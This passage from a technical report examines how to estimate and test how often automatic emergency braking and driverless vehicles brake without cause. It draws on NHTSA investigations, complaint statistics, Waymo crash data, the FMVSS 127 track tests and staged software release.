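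Åsljung tested subset simulation on an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car ahead, in scenes where other cars cut in. Every closeness measure gave an estimate fairly near the actual failure rate. The choice of measure mattered less than in extreme value analysis, probably because subset simulation only needs the measure to rank the scenes correctly. But the method searches only the variations built into the simulator. If these are the speed and distance of a car cutting in, it can't find a failure caused by a false echo from a bridge.

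### How many scenarios are enough

A list of test scenarios may omit a type of scene or leave gaps within a type. Researchers can estimate how likely it is that recorded drives have missed a type of scene, as Hauer and colleagues did. They can also measure, in several ways, how well a collection of scenarios covers a system's operating conditions. Betschinske and colleagues found no published threshold for sufficient coverage, and they doubt that any description of scenarios could include every influence that matters in the real world.

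Gaps within a type arise because engineers can't test every value. If a scene has five variables, such as speed, distance and the angle of the sun, testing ten values of each takes 100,000 tests, and twenty takes 3.2 million. Testing at 40 and 50 km/h also assumes that nothing unusual happens at 47. Betschinske and colleagues cite work showing that this assumption does not hold in general. It is doubtful for AEB in particular because AEB brakes when a value crosses a threshold, so a tiny difference in speed can decide whether it brakes.

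Scenario testing still requires road driving, even with a good simulator. Engineers need recorded traffic to find the scenarios, estimate how often each occurs, and check that the list covers what cars meet on the road. Betschinske and colleagues therefore expect some dependence on road tests to remain, although they report wide agreement that scenario testing will shape the field's future.

They also suggest combining methods, for example by replaying recordings from difficult routes and counting false collision predictions instead of false braking. This could save far more miles than any one method, but the manufacturer would need evidence that the recordings apply to the new car, that the route weights are right, and that the predictions lead to braking as often as assumed. If each of these three assumptions had a 5% risk of being wrong, the combined confidence could be as low as 85%.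 To guarantee 95% overall, the manufacturer would have to show each one with about 98.3% confidence.

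## What fleets in use and official tests can show

A hundred thousand customers' cars, each driven 12,000 miles a year, together cover 3 million miles in less than a day. Ten test cars need almost three and a half years to cover the same distance. Customers also drive a representative mix of roads, in every season, with the software that is on sale. But engineers can review every activation in a test car, while a customer whose car brakes without cause may press the accelerator and drive on without reporting it. Much of the public evidence about unintended braking in customers' cars therefore comes from complaints.

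### A four-year investigation of Tesla

In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, after owners complained that the cars slowed suddenly with nothing ahead. It closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars and concerns adaptive cruise control, Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving". It treats AEB as a separate system, so the case can't show how often Tesla's AEB brakes without cause, but it is a good example of what a regulator can learn from complaints.

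Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA's closing document gives 314 complaints at the time the case opened, but its opening document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), gives 354. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before it closed the case.

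NHTSA closed the case partly because the reports had almost stopped. It also found no collisions, and concluded that the cars had stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause one. Tesla had released two software updates in early 2022 to address the braking. NHTSA added that closing the case did not mean it had found the cars free of safety defects.

### How many events go unreported

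If each of the 695,000 cars drove 12,000 miles in 2025, they covered 8.3 billion miles. Nineteen reports over that distance is one per 440 million miles, a reported rate hundreds of times lower than the target of one unintended braking event per million miles. But if drivers reported only one event in 1,000, the true rate was one per 440,000 miles, more than twice the target.

Nobody knows what share of events drivers report, but Tesla's records show that NHTSA heard of only a small part of them. During the investigation, NHTSA received 1,182 reports and Tesla supplied 25,731. Together these made 25,900 without duplicates, so about one in 22 had reached NHTSA directly. At that ratio, the 19 reports for 2025 would correspond to about 420, or one per 20 million miles. The true rate must be higher, because Tesla didn't hear of every event either and the cars can brake this way only while one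 of the systems is switched on.

The incidents involved 3,547 different cars, about half a percent of the total, averaging seven incidents each. Some cars or commutes may have had the problem much more than others, or a few owners may have reported every event while the rest reported none. Clustering of the first kind would make a small test fleet unreliable, but complaint counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

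Publicity also changes how many people complain. A letter to Tesla from NHTSA (2022), sent eleven weeks after the investigation opened, counted 758 reports, more than double the opening figure. Tesla had released both updates by then, so reports were rising while the braking was probably becoming less common. NHTSA noted that complaints coincided with media coverage, the opening of the investigation and Tesla's 2021 recall over false braking. Reports later fell from several hundred in a few months to 19 in a year. Fading attention may explain part of that decline, but the drop is so large that the updates probably helped too, though the reports don't show by how much.

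### Estimating the silent owners

When two organisations collect complaints about the same fault, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many affected owners are on neither. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. They mark a sample, release it, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

In 2019 NHTSA opened an investigation into allegations that the AEB in Nissan Rogue cars braked with nothing in the way. The investigation covered 553,860 cars. According to NHTSA's *False Automatic Emergency Braking* (2019), the agency knew of 129 affected cars and Nissan knew of 750. The two lists together contained 843 different cars, so 36 were on both. Nissan's list therefore contained 28% of the cars on NHTSA's list. If it also contained 28% of all affected cars, there were about 2,700 of them, roughly three times as many as on the two lists combined.

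The same calculation works for the Honda Insight and Passport. NHTSA had 106 complaints and Honda had 412 reports, which together made 475 distinct cases, so 43 were in both sets. That overlap suggests about 1,000 affected cars.

Both estimates are probably too low. The method assumes that owners who complain to the manufacturer are no more likely than other owners to complain to the regulator, but an owner angry enough to write to one may well write to the other. That increases the overlap and reduces the estimate. Owners who would never complain to anybody are missing from both lists, so the estimates leave them out. The estimates also count cars rather than individual braking events, and one car may brake without cause many times.

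A complaint may also be wrong. Honda suggested that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits. But many owners of the Honda CR-V and Accord reported that dealers could not reproduce the braking or called it normal, so the dealers hadn't explained it either. Owners and dealers would disagree in this way if the car braked needlessly only at particular places, which a dealer's short test drive is unlikely to pass. In its *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Update Notification Letter* (2019), Nissan told dealers that the Rogue's AEB might brake needlessly at certain railway crossings and metal overpasses, and offered a software update.

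Customers' cars find places that trigger needless braking better than any test fleet does. If one bridge in a thousand causes such braking, the test routes may include none of those bridges, but half a million cars will cross them daily. Engineers can learn where to look even from a badly incomplete set of complaints.

### How often false braking ends in a crash

The complaints also give some evidence about the share of unintended brakings that cause a collision, which event-free test miles can't provide. The worked example for the acceptable rate uses an assumed share of one in 20.

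| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Alleged crashes | Reports per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord | about 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 61 |
| Nissan Rogue | 553,860 | 843 | 14 | 60 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 158 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y (not AEB) | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | – |

The total in the first row comes from Carrier Management. NHTSA itself received 1,294 complaints about those cars, so the larger total probably includes Honda's records.

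Among the AEB cases, at most about one report in 60 alleges a crash. The true share per event is probably lower, because people are more likely to report a crash than a fright, and because one report can cover several events. But some crashes may be missed, because when a car is hit from behind, the police and both drivers may blame the driver behind without mentioning the AEB. Still, the assumption that one unintended braking in 20 leads to a collision looks cautious. At one in 60, a limit of one collision per 2 million miles would allow one unintended braking every 33,000 miles.

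It would not be safe to relax a target on that basis, though, because the share depends on how hard and how long a particular system brakes. The Teslas slowed sharply without stopping, and the investigation found no crashes. A system that brakes to a standstill could cause many more.

### Driverless cars that log every hard stop

Driverless taxis have no driver to report needless braking, but their computers can record every instance of hard braking. NHTSA obtained such records from Cruise and Zoox.

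Cruise's 1,194 vehicles braked hard 7,632 times, according to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024). Software identified these events using thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate. NHTSA found that the vehicles contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

That makes one crash per 763 hard stops, but many of the stops must have been necessary. If one in ten was needless, and the needless ones caused all the crashes, one needless stop in 76 ended in a crash. The document gives neither the share of needless stops nor the miles driven, so we can't calculate a rate of unintended braking. Cruise's logs include every hard stop, while most events never become complaints, but only a complaint includes somebody's judgement that the braking was needless.

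Cruise recalled the software in August 2024, and NHTSA closed the case after data showed fewer hard stops following the updates. The drop is encouraging, but hard stops would also fall if the system failed to brake for real obstacles. To show that the updates removed only needless braking, someone would have to classify the hard stops as necessary or needless.

Zoox's fleet was much smaller, at 258 vehicles. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions partly to the vehicles. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injury. The federal crash-reporting order for automated vehicles did not cover one of the four, so even a complete set of mandatory reports would not have included it.

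In some of these cases, a road user behind the vehicle triggered the braking. According to the recall notice from NHTSA (2025), a Zoox vehicle might brake hard when a motorcyclist approached quickly from the rear, or when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. Cruise's recall likewise mentions wrong predictions about road users following closely. The worked example for the acceptable rate assumed that another vehicle was close behind in one of every four unintended brakings. When the follower causes the braking, someone is close behind every time, which by itself cuts the tolerable rate to a quarter.

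### What Waymo's 270 million miles show

Waymo has by far the longest driverless record considered here. Through June 2026, its cars drove 271 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes (82% fewer) than human drivers would have been over the same distance, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

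These two figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,025 injury crashes and Waymo's cars had about 185. Chance would typically change a count of 1,025 by about 32, so it can't explain the gap of 841. The human benchmark could still be wrong, because it depends on estimates of how often people crash on the same streets and how many of their crashes go unreported. But it would have to be more than five times too high to cancel out Waymo's advantage.

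An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles. The reduction varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as the exception. An average over five cities is therefore a poor prediction for a sixth. Quartz (2026) also mentions that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

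Deaths are much harder to judge. At the death rate RAND used, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers, or about 435 million miles if there is one death. Waymo's record is just short of 275 million miles. At the higher American death rate of 2023, a fleet would need 238 million miles with no deaths or 376 million with one, so Waymo's record would be long enough only if it included no deaths, and far too short if it included one.

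Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. It reports 95% fewer such crashes, a reduction of 55, which implies about three instead of 58. For the combined category, that reduction is too large to be due to chance. Waymo's cars were therefore involved in at most about three fatal crashes. Human drivers at the 2023 rate would have caused 3.4 deaths on average over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 3% chance of no deaths, a 14% chance of one or none, and a 55% chance of three or fewer. A record with no fatal crashes would therefore support a claim that Waymo's cars reduce deaths, but one fatal crash would be enough to remove that support.

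The national death rate is also hard to compare with Waymo's record. It includes fast rural roads, where Waymo doesn't operate, and it counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts crashes involving its cars. A proper comparison needs a rate for human drivers on the same streets, counted in the same way.

Even this record is weak evidence about unintended braking, because a system can brake needlessly many times and injure few people. At ten needless stops per million miles, there would have been about 2,700. If one in 1,000 injured somebody, nobody would notice the two or three resulting crashes among the 185. Waymo has a method for estimating the rate of unwanted behaviour from reviewed logs, and such an estimate would be far better evidence than any crash count.

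### Two tests on a dry track

American law sets two track tests for false activation of automatic emergency braking (AEB). They are in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, usually called FMVSS 127. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two stationary dummy cars set 4.5 metres apart.

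Testers carry out each test with and without braking by the driver. In the runs with braking, they press the brake pedal 1.1 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, hard enough to slow it at 0.4 g on average, to check how much AEB adds to the driver's braking. The car fails if AEB adds 0.25 g or more at its peak.

That limit permits braking that customers would notice. A car that loses 10 mph evenly over two seconds slows at about 0.23 g, so it could pass, although Tesla owners complained about losing that much speed.

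The test conditions exclude many known triggers of false braking. The tests take place in daylight on a dry, straight, nearly level track, without rain, fog or a low sun ahead. No other objects may stand within 7.4 metres of the car's path. The car also must not pass under any bridge, sign or gantry, so a system that brakes under every low bridge could pass both tests.

Passing a few runs is also weak evidence of how rarely a car brakes without cause. Ten runs over the plate without hard braking show, at 95% confidence, only that the car brakes hard at fewer than about one plate in four, and even this assumes that repeated runs over the same plate are independent. If a customer crosses such a plate every 100 miles, the target allows hard braking at no more than one plate in 10,000. The tests can catch a gross fault, because a car that brakes at every steel plate fails on the first run.

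United Nations Regulation 152, which covers AEB in cars and vans, requires manufacturers to show how their systems avoid braking when no collision is imminent, using scenarios such as a turn at a junction and a curve with a guard rail and a stationary car. The curve scenario covers errors in path prediction, which neither American test does. However, a handful of scenarios cannot establish how often a system brakes without cause per mile.

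FMVSS 127 also makes false braking matter more because it generally forbids a switch that lets drivers turn AEB off, with exceptions for police vehicles, towing and some off-road driving. An owner whose car keeps braking at the same overpass would have to put up with the braking or take another route.

The standard still applies from September 2029, since the two-year extension announced in November 2026 is only a proposal. NHTSA justifies the extension with preliminary tests in which 2025 models had difficulty avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. Manufacturers may address these missed obstacles by making AEB more sensitive at the speeds where needless braking is most dangerous. Two daytime tests at 80 km/h would probably not detect any resulting increase in needless braking.

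### Releasing first and watching afterwards

Road and track tests cannot show everything before release, so a manufacturer might release a system and monitor it in customers' cars. The case for doing this is strong for AEB. NHTSA cites an estimate that AEB prevents half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. At the 2023 rate, three million cars each driving 12,000 miles a year would have about 19,000 such crashes annually, so AEB would prevent more than 9,000. The 47 crashes alleged in the Honda CR-V and Accord case occurred over several years. Even if only one in 100 was reported, the total would be 4,700, fewer than AEB in these cars would have prevented in one year.

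The objection is that the people who benefit aren't always the people who bear the risk. The owner of a car with AEB chose to buy it and gets the protection, but the motorcyclist behind had no say and may not know that the car can brake by itself. Every collision in the Zoox case involved somebody outside a car. A favourable total doesn't answer this objection, especially when the manufacturer could have found the fault more safely.

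Releasing the software in stages reduces the risk considerably. Suppose an update causes one unintended braking event per 10,000 miles, roughly the rate that the reports about Tesla's 2021 update suggested, and one in 60 of these events leads to a crash. If a million cars receive the update on the same day, they will brake without cause about 3,300 times in the first 24 hours and have about 55 crashes. If only 1,000 cars receive it, they will average about three such events that day, with a 96% chance of at least one and about a 5% chance of a crash.

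But staged release works only if the cars record the events. If the manufacturer relies on complaints and hears of one event in 1,000, it would wait about 300 days on average for the first report from the thousand cars. Every car would have the update long before then. NHTSA considered requiring data storage as an alternative to its track tests, but FMVSS 127 does not require it. That seems a missed opportunity, because stored data could have provided a count of events, which complaints do not.

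Customers' cars can also run the new AEB in the background without letting it brake, as Li Auto did. This answers most of the objection, because the software can't cause a rear-end collision if it can't brake. With a hundred thousand cars and Li Auto's ratio of about a hundred justified activations to each false one, a system exactly at the target would produce about three false activations and 300 justified ones a day. That is few enough for experts to review each one twice.

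A day's driving covers only one day's weather, so the manufacturer would need to spread the miles over a year. It would also have to set the pass rule in advance, for example with Wald's sequential test, which allows daily checking. The software would begin to brake only after it passed, first in a few thousand cars, where the manufacturer could observe how drivers behind respond to a false stop, which silent running can't show.
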